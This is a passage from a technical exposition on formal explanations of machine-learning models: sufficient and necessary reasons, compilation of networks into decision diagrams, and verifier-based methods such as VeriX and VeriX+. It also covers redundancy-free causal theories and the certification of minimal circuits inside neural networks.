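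A common target is the ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, until it reaches an output. For the four-feature model, the diagram represents a 16-row table with six test nodes. It tests x₁ first. If x₁ is 1, the total needs only 1 more, so the output is 1 as soon as x₂, x₃ or x₄ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1 only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and x₄ makes no difference.

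To check whether {2, 3} is sufficient, we remove the branches for x₂=0 and x₃=0 and look for a path that still ends in 0. There is none, so {2, 3} is sufficient. This check takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, however many inputs the diagram covers.

The four-feature model has the same form as an artificial neuron with a step activation, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) take a network of such neurons, turn each neuron into a small logical circuit, and connect the circuits as the neurons are connected. They then compile the result into a sentential decision diagram, which is related to an ordered binary decision diagram but can be exponentially smaller.

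Even a single neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights may need a diagram with on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, the bound falls to about n times the sum of their absolute values, because the nodes only need to record a running total. Rounding the weights can therefore make the diagram smaller. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart from 256 pixels. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. With five digits, compilation ran out of memory in all ten trials.

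A complete network classified 16×16 black-and-white images of the same two digits. It slid a 3×3 filter over the image and a 2×2 filter over the result, which produced a 3×3 grid of inputs for one final neuron. The network was 98.74% accurate, and its compiled form had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason consisted of three white pixels, out of 256 pixels in the image.

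Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels in a sufficient reason for 0 and filled in the other 253 so that the image looked like a 1. The network still classified it as a 0, as the sufficient reason guarantees. The explanation holds however the other pixels are filled in, and it shows how little of a digit's shape this network requires.

The size of the compiled form depends on what the network has learned as well as on its architecture. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to separate 1s from 2s, starting from different random values. Their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, but one compiled to 1,298 nodes and the other to 203. The network with the smaller compiled form was also much less robust. On average, changing 3.62 pixels was enough to change its answer, compared with 11.77 for the other network. The compiled forms made it feasible to compute these averages over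 all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

Other restrictions make compilation easier. The 2021 paper *BDD4BNN* studies binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. A neuron in such a network in effect checks whether at least k of its n inputs have the right value, and a diagram with on the order of (n − k) × k nodes can represent this check. The paper uses the diagrams to compute prime implicant explanations.

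A compiled form can be used to answer more than one kind of question. Darwiche and Hirth use a suitable diagram to obtain a single formula that covers all the sufficient reasons for an output, in time proportional to the diagram's size. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial also shows how to obtain reasons that replace an input's value with a range. In one example, a decision tree outputs yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The more general reason is that the person is at least 18 years old with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 years old with an index of at least 25.

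The difficult step is compiling a model into one of these logical forms. Darwiche wrote in 2020 that research on the forms themselves seemed to be ahead of research on compilation, and he regarded better compilers as the main requirement for larger applications.

### Asking a solver about the original network

Ignatiev and colleagues avoid compilation by describing the network as a list of constraints and passing each question to a general-purpose solver as it arises. They tried SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which handle logical formulas that include arithmetic, and MILP (mixed integer linear programming) solvers, which handle linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

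ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the part of the network that needs care. The neuron h₁ = max(a + b − 1, 0) becomes the equation a + b − 1 = y − s, where y is the neuron's output, s is a spare variable and neither may be negative. A yes-or-no variable z forces y or s to be zero. When a and b are both 1, the solution is y = 1 and s = 0, and when both are 0, it is y = 0 and s = 1. Without z, the equation would also allow y = 1.5 and s = 0.5 when a and b are both 1, although the neuron's actual output is 1. To test a set of features, the solver fixes their values and searches for a solution in which the network predicts another class.

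The networks in these experiments from 2018 had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, the MILP solver found a minimal explanation in 0.06 to 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. The explanations were often long, averaging 60.5% of the features. Minimum explanations were a little shorter but took much longer to find. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, they averaged 9.39 features instead of 11.42, and took an average of 2.89 seconds instead of 0.06. On three of the datasets, the search for minimum explanations did not finish all the samples within half an hour.

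Images were harder to explain. On pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 784 pixels per image and at most 20 hidden neurons, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds with the MILP solver and contained 64% of the pixels on average. The SMT solvers could not explain any image within an hour, and neither type of solver found a minimum explanation in that time. When the algorithm tried the pixels row by row from the top left, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave explanations that were easier to relate to the digit. Both orders give minimal explanations, because the definition of minimality does not include readability.

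Ignatiev and colleagues also explained the voting record of the Republican for whom Shih, Choi and Darwiche had found sufficient reasons of nine votes or more. For four neural networks trained on the same data, they found explanations of three to five votes, which they call impressive. But the networks compute different functions from the Bayesian classifier, so the shorter explanations are evidence about those models, not about a better way of explaining.

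### Neural-network verifiers and restricted distances

A verifier is a program that proves a property of a network for every input in a region, or finds a counterexample. Verifiers built for neural networks can replace the general-purpose solvers without changing the deletion algorithm. VeriX uses a verifier called Marabou. VeriX also lets the free pixels vary only within a ball around the original image, so its results are distance-restricted explanations.

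We can see the effect of the distance in the four-feature model by limiting how many free features may change at once.

| Free features that may change | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set |
| 2 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| 3 or 4 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} |

If only one feature can change, the total falls from 8 to 5 at worst, so no feature needs to be fixed. If two can change, fixing feature 1 is enough, because changing any two of the others lowers the total by at most 4. The sizes of sufficient sets measured at different distances (numbers of allowed changes) are therefore not comparable.

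When pixels could vary by up to 5% on MNIST, VeriX's explanations averaged 180.6 pixels and took 175 seconds each. On photographs of German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), with a limit of 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. For these results, VeriX tried the pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with those whose change affects the network's confidence least. Trying them in random order on MNIST raised the average explanation size to 294.2 pixels.

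Anchors, a popular method that only requires the output to be very likely, was much faster, at 13 seconds per MNIST image, but its explanations averaged 494.9 pixels. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of these explanations by overlaying each with 1,000 other images from the dataset, and only 37 kept the prediction every time. The test shows that Anchors can fail, but it is not a fair comparison with VeriX, because such overlays can go far outside the ball that VeriX's guarantee covers.

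Computing time grows quickly with the size of the network. With a limit of 3%, a traffic-sign explanation took 11 minutes for a small fully connected network and 3.6 hours for a convolutional one, although the average check took under two seconds. The total is long because each pixel needs its own check, which may have to rule out every other class.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX designed to use fewer checks. VeriX+ first tries to free half of the pixels at once. If the verifier approves, the whole batch is freed. If not, the program splits the batch in two and continues with each half. This returns the same explanation as checking the pixels one by one in the same order. It can need far fewer checks when most pixels are unnecessary, but at worst it needs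 almost two per pixel. VeriX+ also checks the most likely rival class first, because a counterexample will probably turn up there.

Checking the pixels in a better order makes the explanations smaller. VeriX+ varies each pixel within the ball and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It then starts with the pixels that can lower this score the least. The next table gives the average size and time before and after these changes, with limits of 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other two datasets. CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

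| Dataset and network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 pixels, 92 s | 179.5 pixels, 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 pixels, 439 s | 100.8 pixels, 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 pixels, 615 s | 333.6 pixels, 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 pixels, 1,898 s | 355.8 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 588.9 pixels, 438 s | 465.8 pixels, 239 s |
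| CIFAR10, convolutional | 664.8 pixels, 1,617 s | 553.5 pixels, 371 s |

The averages leave out images for which the empty set is sufficient. On the traffic signs, explanations found with the new order had over a third fewer pixels than those found with the old order, even though the latter were already minimal. Wu and colleagues also tried QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer method that can return a different minimal set. It shortened the explanations with the old order but made almost no difference with the new one.

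*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza et al., 2024) also uses a search based on halving. According to Wu and colleagues, the search restarts each time it finds a pixel to keep, so it always needs more checks than there are features. They find the paper's methods for running checks in parallel more promising.

Explanation size also varies with whether the prediction is correct and how the network was trained. For an MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. The average for correct predictions fell to 128 when the network was trained on deliberately perturbed images.

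### Approximate verifiers, abstraction and refinement

Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether a set of features is sufficient. An incomplete verifier relies on bounds that may be too loose to decide, so it sometimes returns "unknown". When it does, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature it was testing, so the resulting set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

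Suppose the verifier cannot handle the four-feature total exactly and uses the lower bound 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ instead. If this bound reaches 4, so does the true total. Trying the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, the algorithm frees feature 4, because the bound for {1, 2, 3} is exactly 4, and then keeps the rest. The result {1, 2, 3} is sufficient, but {1, 2} would have been enough.

The same happens in real networks. When Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced VeriX's complete verifier with an incomplete one, the average MNIST explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, where the ball was smaller, the explanations grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels and the time hardly changed. The incomplete verifier also made it possible to explain larger networks, taking about half an hour per image for an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLU units and under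 two and a half hours for a traffic-sign network with 106,416.

This is a serious loss for anyone applying the regularity theory, because a set with superfluous members does not meet clause 1, even if it is proven sufficient. Time limits can also leave superfluous members in the set, even with a complete verifier. VeriX stops each check after 300 seconds and keeps any pixel whose check runs out of time in the explanation, whether or not the output depends on it.

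In abstraction and refinement, the analyst first replaces the network with a smaller, rougher one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If fixing a set of features prevents the output from changing in the smaller network, it does so in the original too. The analyst then restores some of the detail to reduce the smaller network's errors and tries to free more features. In the example, replacing the rough total with the true one lets the algorithm drop feature 3 from {1, 2, 3}, leaving {1, 2}. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested this approach in 2018 for handling larger networks, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), by Bassan and co-authors, applies it to sufficient explanations of neural networks.

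### Neural additive models

All these methods take the network as it is. It is also possible to choose an architecture that makes the problem easier. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant. For a yes-or-no classification, the answer is yes if the sum is at least zero. The four-feature model is a very simple case, with β₀ = −4 and the functions 3x₁, 2x₂, 2x₃ and x₄.

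Each network takes only one feature as input, so how far a feature can push the sum towards the opposite answer does not depend on the other features. The worst case for several free features is therefore the sum of their separate worst cases. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find minimum explanations, ranking the features by how far each can push the sum. If an explanation leaves out a feature that ranks above one of its members, swapping the two keeps it sufficient. So some minimum explanation always consists of the top-ranked features, and only the number of features remains to be found.

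In the example, the possible drops are 3, 2, 2 and 1. Fixing only the top feature guarantees a total of 3, which is too low. Fixing the top two guarantees 5, so {1, 2} is a minimum explanation. The deletion algorithm also finds this set if it starts from the bottom of the ranking. A general network has no such ranking, because how much one feature can lower the output depends on the values of the others.

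To rank the features, a verifier examines each one-feature network separately and narrows an interval around its lowest output until the features' intervals no longer overlap. These checks are small and can run in parallel. A binary search then finds the number of features to fix, using a number of queries about the full model that grows only logarithmically with n. The intervals for tied features, such as features 2 and 3 in the example, would never separate, but Bassan and colleagues prove that their method still finishes after a number of steps proportional to the size of the model's description.

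They compared it with the deletion algorithm on a breast cancer dataset and two credit datasets, CREDIT and FICO HELOC. The deletion algorithm used the sensitivity order and was meant to find only a minimal set.

| Dataset | Minimum explanation by ranking | Minimal explanation by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 features, 36 s | 16.27 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.76 features, 133 s | 3.82 features, 408 s |
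| FICO HELOC | 5.59 features, 318 s | 9.45 features, 250 s |

The new method found smaller explanations on every dataset, but it was slower than deletion on FICO HELOC, although the paper describes it as faster in general. Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per question produced even smaller explanations in about 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient.

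The theoretical gain also depends on the inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that minimum explanations of additive models can be found in polynomial time if each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, but that the problem is hard in the worst case if the features are continuous.

Additivity also limits what a model can compute. No neural additive model can classify inputs by whether a and b have the same value. It would have to give (0, 0) and (1, 1) scores of at least zero, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) scores below zero. But each pair of inputs contains one 0 and one 1 for each feature, so an additive model's scores for the two pairs must have the same sum.

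## Finding every sufficient reason and removing redundant ones

The deletion algorithm returns one sufficient reason, which corresponds to one disjunct in Harbecke's definition. Clause 2 of that definition requires the whole disjunction to cover every case of the phenomenon with no redundant disjuncts. Applying it means finding all the minimally sufficient conditions and then removing any that the others make redundant. Explainability researchers have methods for finding all the sufficient reasons for an output, but removing some of them could be a mistake for their purposes.

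### Complete and necessary reasons

Darwiche and Hirth call the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons for an output its complete reason. For Greg, the applicant with low grades, the complete reason is that he passed the exam and had either applied before or worked, which combines two sufficient reasons. Susan does not satisfy this condition, because a complete reason covers only cases that get the same output for a reason they share with the original case.

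Take again the model that outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 4, with the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Its four sufficient reasons give the complete reason

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

An equivalent way to write this is

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄).

At least one feature in each bracket of the second formula must keep its value. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call these sets of features necessary reasons. Here they are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Setting features 1 and 2 to 0 lowers the total to 3 and changes the output, while setting only one of them to 0 leaves the total at 5 or 6.

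Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" more narrowly, to mean the only sufficient reason for an output. In that sense, the output above has no necessary reason. The broader sense matches what other researchers call a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output while all other features stay the same.

The word "can" matters when features have more than two values. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a university rejects an applicant with a medium grade average who failed both the essay and the interview. The grade average and the essay together form a necessary reason. The applicant would get in with high grades and a passed essay, but with low grades and a passed essay the classifier would still reject them, for a different reason. If all the features in a necessary reason are binary, there is only one way to change them all, and it always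 changes the output.

### Hitting sets

A hitting set for a collection of sets has at least one member in common with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient reasons for an output are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its necessary reasons, and vice versa. They derived this from a theorem in Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems.

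When some features are fixed and the rest are free, the output can change only if the free features include a whole necessary reason. The fixed features are therefore sufficient exactly when they include at least one member of every necessary reason. In the example, a set without feature 1 must contain feature 2 to include a member of {1, 2} and feature 3 to include a member of {1, 3}. Both features also belong to {2, 3, 4}, so the set needs nothing more. A set with feature 1 needs only one of the other three. This gives the same four sufficient reasons as before. The argument also works for components, with "blocking sets" in place of necessary reasons, as long as adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

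Therefore, a feature belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some necessary reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. So we can establish that feature 4 matters from {2, 3, 4}, without finding {1, 4}. This helps because necessary reasons are often much smaller than sufficient ones. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed one reason of each kind for 3,755 predictions by small ReLU networks with 7 to 60 inputs. The sufficient reasons had 19.7 features on average, and the necessary reasons had 2.1.

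The duality also gives a method for finding every explanation of both kinds, which *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies to simple machines that read strings of symbols. Like the search for a minimum set, the method proposes hitting sets. If a proposed set is not sufficient, changing the features outside it can change the output, so the method shrinks those features to a necessary reason and records it. If the set is sufficient, the method records it as a sufficient reason. It then proposes another set, skipping any that contains a known sufficient reason, and stops when there are none left to propose.

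If the proposed set is sufficient, it needs no shrinking, because every smaller set misses a necessary reason and so cannot be sufficient. The table shows one possible run on the four-feature model.

| Proposed set | Lowest possible total | What the round adds |
|---|---|---|
| the empty set | 0 | necessary reason {2, 3, 4} |
| {2} | 2 | necessary reason {1, 3} |
| {3} | 2 | necessary reason {1, 2} |
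| {1, 2} | 5 | sufficient reason {1, 2} |
| {1, 3} | 5 | sufficient reason {1, 3} |
| {1, 4} | 4 | sufficient reason {1, 4} |
| {2, 3} | 4 | sufficient reason {2, 3} |

Each round adds one explanation of either kind, so the number of rounds depends on how many explanations there are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adapts the method to use recognisable concepts in an image instead of features.

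In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found all the explanations for every case in six datasets. The models were ensembles of 50 small decision trees per class, not neural networks. The table gives averages per case.

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
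| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| German | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |

These lists are manageable, but the number of explanations can grow exponentially, which also makes counting them difficult. Suppose an output has 20 necessary reasons, each a pair of features, and no two pairs overlap. Each sufficient reason then consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, which is over a million.

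Listing every smallest change that alters an output can be slow for similar reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on tree ensembles in the 2026 experiments. They counted different new values for the same features as different changes. The search exceeded its five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. One of the predictions for which it finished had 17,697 such changes.

### When a sufficient reason is redundant

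The switch function (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), with A as the switch, has a third prime implicant, B ∧ C. A regularity theorist drops it because the other two already cover every case in which the function is true. Both of those are needed, since only A ∧ B covers the input A=1, B=1, C=0, and only ¬A ∧ C covers A=0, B=0, C=1. But when all three inputs are 1, {B=1, C=1} is still a sufficient reason, as is {A=1, B=1}.

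Darwiche and Hirth warn that explanations may be incomplete if redundant prime implicants are left out of the list, and this example shows why. The output on 1, 1, 1 has two sufficient reasons, {A=1, B=1} and {B=1, C=1}. Because of the second, the output is still 1 on 0, 1, 1, where only A has changed. If {A=1, B=1} were the only sufficient reason, changing A alone would have to change the output.

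B ∧ C is redundant in one project but not in the other because the two compare it with different alternatives. A complete reason contains only values that the input actually has, so the complete reason for the input 1, 1, 1 leaves out ¬A ∧ C, the disjunct that would make B ∧ C redundant. No disjunct of a complete reason is ever redundant. If we keep the values in one sufficient reason and change all the input's other values, the new input satisfies that reason but none of the others, since each of them includes at least one changed value. Redundancy appears only when we combine the reasons for different inputs into one theory of the output, as Harbecke's account of types requires.

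The philosophers Baumgartner and Falk (2023), in *Boolean Difference-Making*, explain why a theory of causation should remove redundant disjuncts. In their example, a city gets electricity if its wind farm is working and there is wind, or if its nuclear plant is working. An alarm sounds if either the wind farm or the nuclear plant is not working. Three conditions are then minimally sufficient for the city to have power:

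- the wind farm is working and there is wind;
- the nuclear plant is working;
- the alarm is silent.

A silent alarm means both stations are working, so it guarantees that the city has power, but it does not cause the power supply. Under Mackie's INUS analysis, it would count as a cause. Baumgartner and Falk exclude it because the other two conditions already cover every case in which the city has power.

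Baumgartner and Falk accept a statement of the form "Π if and only if B" as a candidate for a causal reading only if it meets two conditions. Π must be a disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions for B, and dropping any disjunct must leave some case of B uncovered. They call such a statement an RDN-biconditional, where RDN stands for "redundancy-free disjunctive normal form". Harbecke's clause 2 imposes the same requirements on mechanisms. Baumgartner and Falk's theory is about causation and excludes factors related by constitution.

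Whole statements can be redundant too. In the city example, the nuclear plant is working if and only if either the alarm is silent or the city has power while the wind farm is not working. This statement is true and has no superfluous part, but it expresses a cause in terms of its effects. Baumgartner and Falk remove it because it follows from the statements about the power supply and the alarm. When they generated causal structures at random, about 35% produced misleading statements of this kind.

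Removing redundant disjuncts eliminated the alarm from the theory of the power supply but eliminated no value from the theory of the switch, because the switch function's inputs can take every combination of values, whereas the alarm cannot be silent when the nuclear plant is down. In a full table, removing redundant disjuncts never eliminates a value. If A=1 belongs to a prime implicant, then in some case changing only A from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A disjunction can be correct both before and after that change only if one of its disjuncts contains A=1.

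### Several redundancy-free disjunctions

Even a full table can fit more than one redundancy-free disjunction. Consider the function that returns 1 unless a, b and c all have the same value. It has six prime implicants, since any two inputs that differ guarantee an output of 1 and there are two ways in which each of the three pairs can differ. Two disjunctions cover all the positive cases with three disjuncts each:

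- (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a)
- (b ∧ ¬a) ∨ (c ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬c)

Three more disjunctions have four disjuncts each. One expresses the condition that a differs from c or b differs from c, and the other two use different pairs of inputs. All five disjunctions are redundancy-free and logically equivalent, so input-output data can't give a reason to prefer one over another. Choosing the shortest would still leave two.

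Including all six prime implicants does not solve the problem. Every positive input satisfies exactly two of them, so any one of the six could be removed and the rest would still cover every positive input. The complete reason for a single output avoids this difficulty because it is unique. For the input 1, 0, 0, it is a ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c).

Baumgartner and Falk discuss a function that differs from this one only in returning 0 on the input 0, 0, 1. Its behaviour fits two redundancy-free disjunctions:

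- (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C)
- (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

Baumgartner and Falk argue that A ∧ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C cannot both be alternative causes, because a cause has to make a difference when all the alternatives are absent. C makes a difference only when A and B are both 1, and then A ∧ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C either both hold or both fail. They therefore read the data as supporting one theory *or* the other.

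They resolve the ambiguity by looking for further factors. In the example, they add a factor E, and the original table covers only the cases where E is 1. When E is 0, A ∧ ¬C no longer guarantees the outcome but B ∧ ¬C still does, so they choose the second disjunction. They assume that further factors can always resolve such ambiguities, because they take the actual world to have one definite causal structure. Their theory would not apply to a world in which a complete table of the facts still left the causes ambiguous.

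This assumption is harder to use for a neural network with only three binary inputs, because there are no more inputs to add. Two networks could compute the not-all-equal function with different hidden neurons, with each network's neurons matching a different one of the three-part disjunctions above. If we recorded the hidden activations on ordinary inputs, all five disjunctions would still be true, because the inputs fully determine those activations. We could tell the networks apart by examining their connections or intervening on their neurons.

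Still, the same input values matter in all five disjunctions. Each contains a, b, c and their negations, and they differ only in how these values are combined. As the argument about full tables implies, the values are always the same when every combination can occur. When some combinations are missing, theories can also differ in which factors they include. For example, another of Baumgartner and Falk's tables fits both "E if and only if A or B" and "E if and only if A or C", because B and C always have the same value when A is absent.

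### Models with several levels

Mierau and colleagues face both kinds of ambiguity when they try to recover whole mechanisms from data. Their program, mLCA (multi-level coincidence analysis), takes a table of 0s and 1s with a column for each factor and a row for each observed combination. An extra row marks the start of each higher level with "<<". The program's own routine for deriving formulas from the table requires error-free data, but it can also import formulas from the two standard configurational programs.

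The program needs the levels beforehand because causes and constituents produce the same pattern in a table. In the paper's main example, H is a factor on the lowest level and helps to constitute A on the level above. H occurs if and only if A does, so the table doesn't show whether H causes A or partly constitutes it. Ranking the factors does not help the standard programs. If they allow only lower-ranked factors as causes of higher-ranked ones, they miss all the causal relations within a level. If they also allow causes of equal rank, they mix levels in a single causal structure.

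Once the levels are set, mLCA sorts the formulas. All the factors on the left of a formula must belong to one level. If the factor on the right belongs to the same level, the formula is a candidate causal relation. If it belongs to the next level up, the formula is a candidate constitutive relation. The program discards all other formulas. It then builds causal models for each level, with at most one formula per effect and no circles, and connects the levels.

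On the lowest level of the example, D and E together produce H, F and G together produce I, and H and I together produce J. The table supports four formulas for J:

- D ∧ E ∧ F ∧ G
- D ∧ E ∧ I
- F ∧ G ∧ H
- H ∧ I

The four models are equivalent, because H occurs exactly when D and E do, and I occurs exactly when F and G do, but they describe different causal structures. D, E, F and G influence J through H and I in the model with H ∧ I, but directly in the model with D ∧ E ∧ F ∧ G. Seven factors on one level are thus enough to give four models. The choices multiply with each further level, and Mierau and colleagues report that the number of solutions "increases significantly" as factors are added, without giving a growth rate.

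Factors that always occur together add models. The program has to connect them without a circle and without giving any factor two rival explanations. These rules allow 2 ways to connect two such factors, 9 ways to connect three and 64 ways to connect four.

To test mLCA, Mierau and colleagues generated 10,000 random tables with six factors on a single level and compared its models with those of CNA, a standard program. After they filtered CNA's output to match mLCA's rules, the two programs agreed on all 9,539 tables they compared. They stopped there because some tables took several minutes. They had sorted the tables by the size of CNA's output, so the 461 they left out were the ones with the most output. They had no other program to compare with for multi-level data, so they built tables from several known mechanisms and confirmed that the original model was among mLCA's solutions.

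They conclude that choosing one model from the solutions is partly pragmatic and depends in part on researchers' abilities, interests and goals. The table records only which factors are present or absent, so better analysis of the same data cannot shorten the list of models. Choosing the best model for each level separately can produce models that contradict each other, such as a chain on one level and a common cause on another. Prior causal knowledge would rule out many models, but the program is supposed to supply that kind of knowledge. Preferring simpler models can remove a factor that a scientist wants to understand or intervene on. They think researchers may assume that the true model is on the list but may never know which one it is.

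That pessimism concerns tables of coincidences, and a trained network provides more evidence than such a table. If D to J were neurons, an analyst could check whether J receives its input from H and I or directly from D, E, F and G. Checking the connections would not settle every question, because a neuron may have inputs that make no difference to the behaviour under study, and the analyst would still have to decide what counts as a level.

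## Finding a minimal sufficient set of network components

An analyst can run the deletion algorithm on a network's components as well as its inputs, removing a component whenever the remaining circuit still matches the full network. Hadad and colleagues, who say they were the first to use neural-network verifiers to find circuits, faced two complications. The verifier must compare two networks instead of examining one, and adding a component to a sufficient set can make it insufficient.

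### Certifying a circuit over a region

A circuit can match the full network on every test image and still differ from it on images that look the same to a person. Hadad and colleagues therefore require agreement throughout a continuous region. Let f_G be the function that the full network computes and f_C the function that the circuit computes. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z,

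where δ is a tolerance and the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. In practice Z consists of small balls around a few chosen inputs.

A patching-robust circuit instead has to withstand changes in the replacement values. Its output on a fixed input x must stay within δ of f_G(x) when the components outside the circuit take the activations they have on any input in Z. Ordinary resampling tries a limited number of replacement values, whereas this test covers every value that inputs in Z produce.

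Verifiers normally examine a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, it works like this:

1. Make a copy of the circuit, with fixed values in place of the missing components.
2. Feed the same input to the full network and the copy.
3. Treat the pair as one larger network that outputs both sets of scores.
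4. Ask the verifier for an input in Z on which the scores differ by more than δ. If there is none, the circuit is input-robust.

For patching robustness, the full network runs on z, which can be anywhere in Z, and passes the activations of the non-circuit components to the copy, which runs on x. Adding a third branch lets one certify both kinds of robustness at once.

The small network that detects whether a and b match outputs h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(a + b − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(1 − a − b, 0). Suppose the circuit keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to 0, the tolerance is 0.1, and a and b can be any real numbers within a distance r of 1. The circuit's output differs from the network's by h₂, which is 0 whenever a + b is at least 1, so the circuit is input-robust for r = 0.5. It is not input-robust for r = 0.6, because h₂ is 0.2 when a and b are both 0.4, a difference that a test on the input 1, 1 alone would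 miss.

### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues use a network with six components to show that "minimal" can mean several things. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are binary, and x₁ ⊕ x₂ (exclusive or, XOR) is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The components are:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The network combines all six with XOR. The XOR of two equal values is 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and the output is x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0. A circuit counts as faithful only if it returns x₂ on all four inputs.

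A faithful circuit is then

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful;
- subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is faithful;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

Subset-minimal circuits are minimal in the sense that applies to sufficient reasons, and cardinally minimal circuits are minimum.

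| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | yes | no | no | no |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₂, v₄} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {v₁} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hadad and colleagues present the five-component circuit as only quasi-minimal, but it also meets their definition of local minimality. Removing v₁ leaves an output of 0, and removing any other component means that its counterpart is no longer cancelled.

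In this network, a circuit that contains v₁ is faithful exactly when each pair of twins is either complete or missing. A circuit without v₁ is faithful exactly when it contains one member of each pair, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Including v₆ makes no difference. The five minimal circuits are therefore {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}.

### How deletion gets stuck

Starting from the full network, the deletion algorithm can remove only v₆, whatever order it tries the components in. It stops with five components, although one would have been enough. A second pass removes nothing, because each remaining component is now indispensable.

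For inputs, a single pass is enough because any set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient. This is not always true of components, because restoring a component changes what the circuit computes. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} is faithful again. So when the algorithm finds that the network fails without v₂, a smaller circuit without v₂ may still be faithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes it still passes after gaining components.

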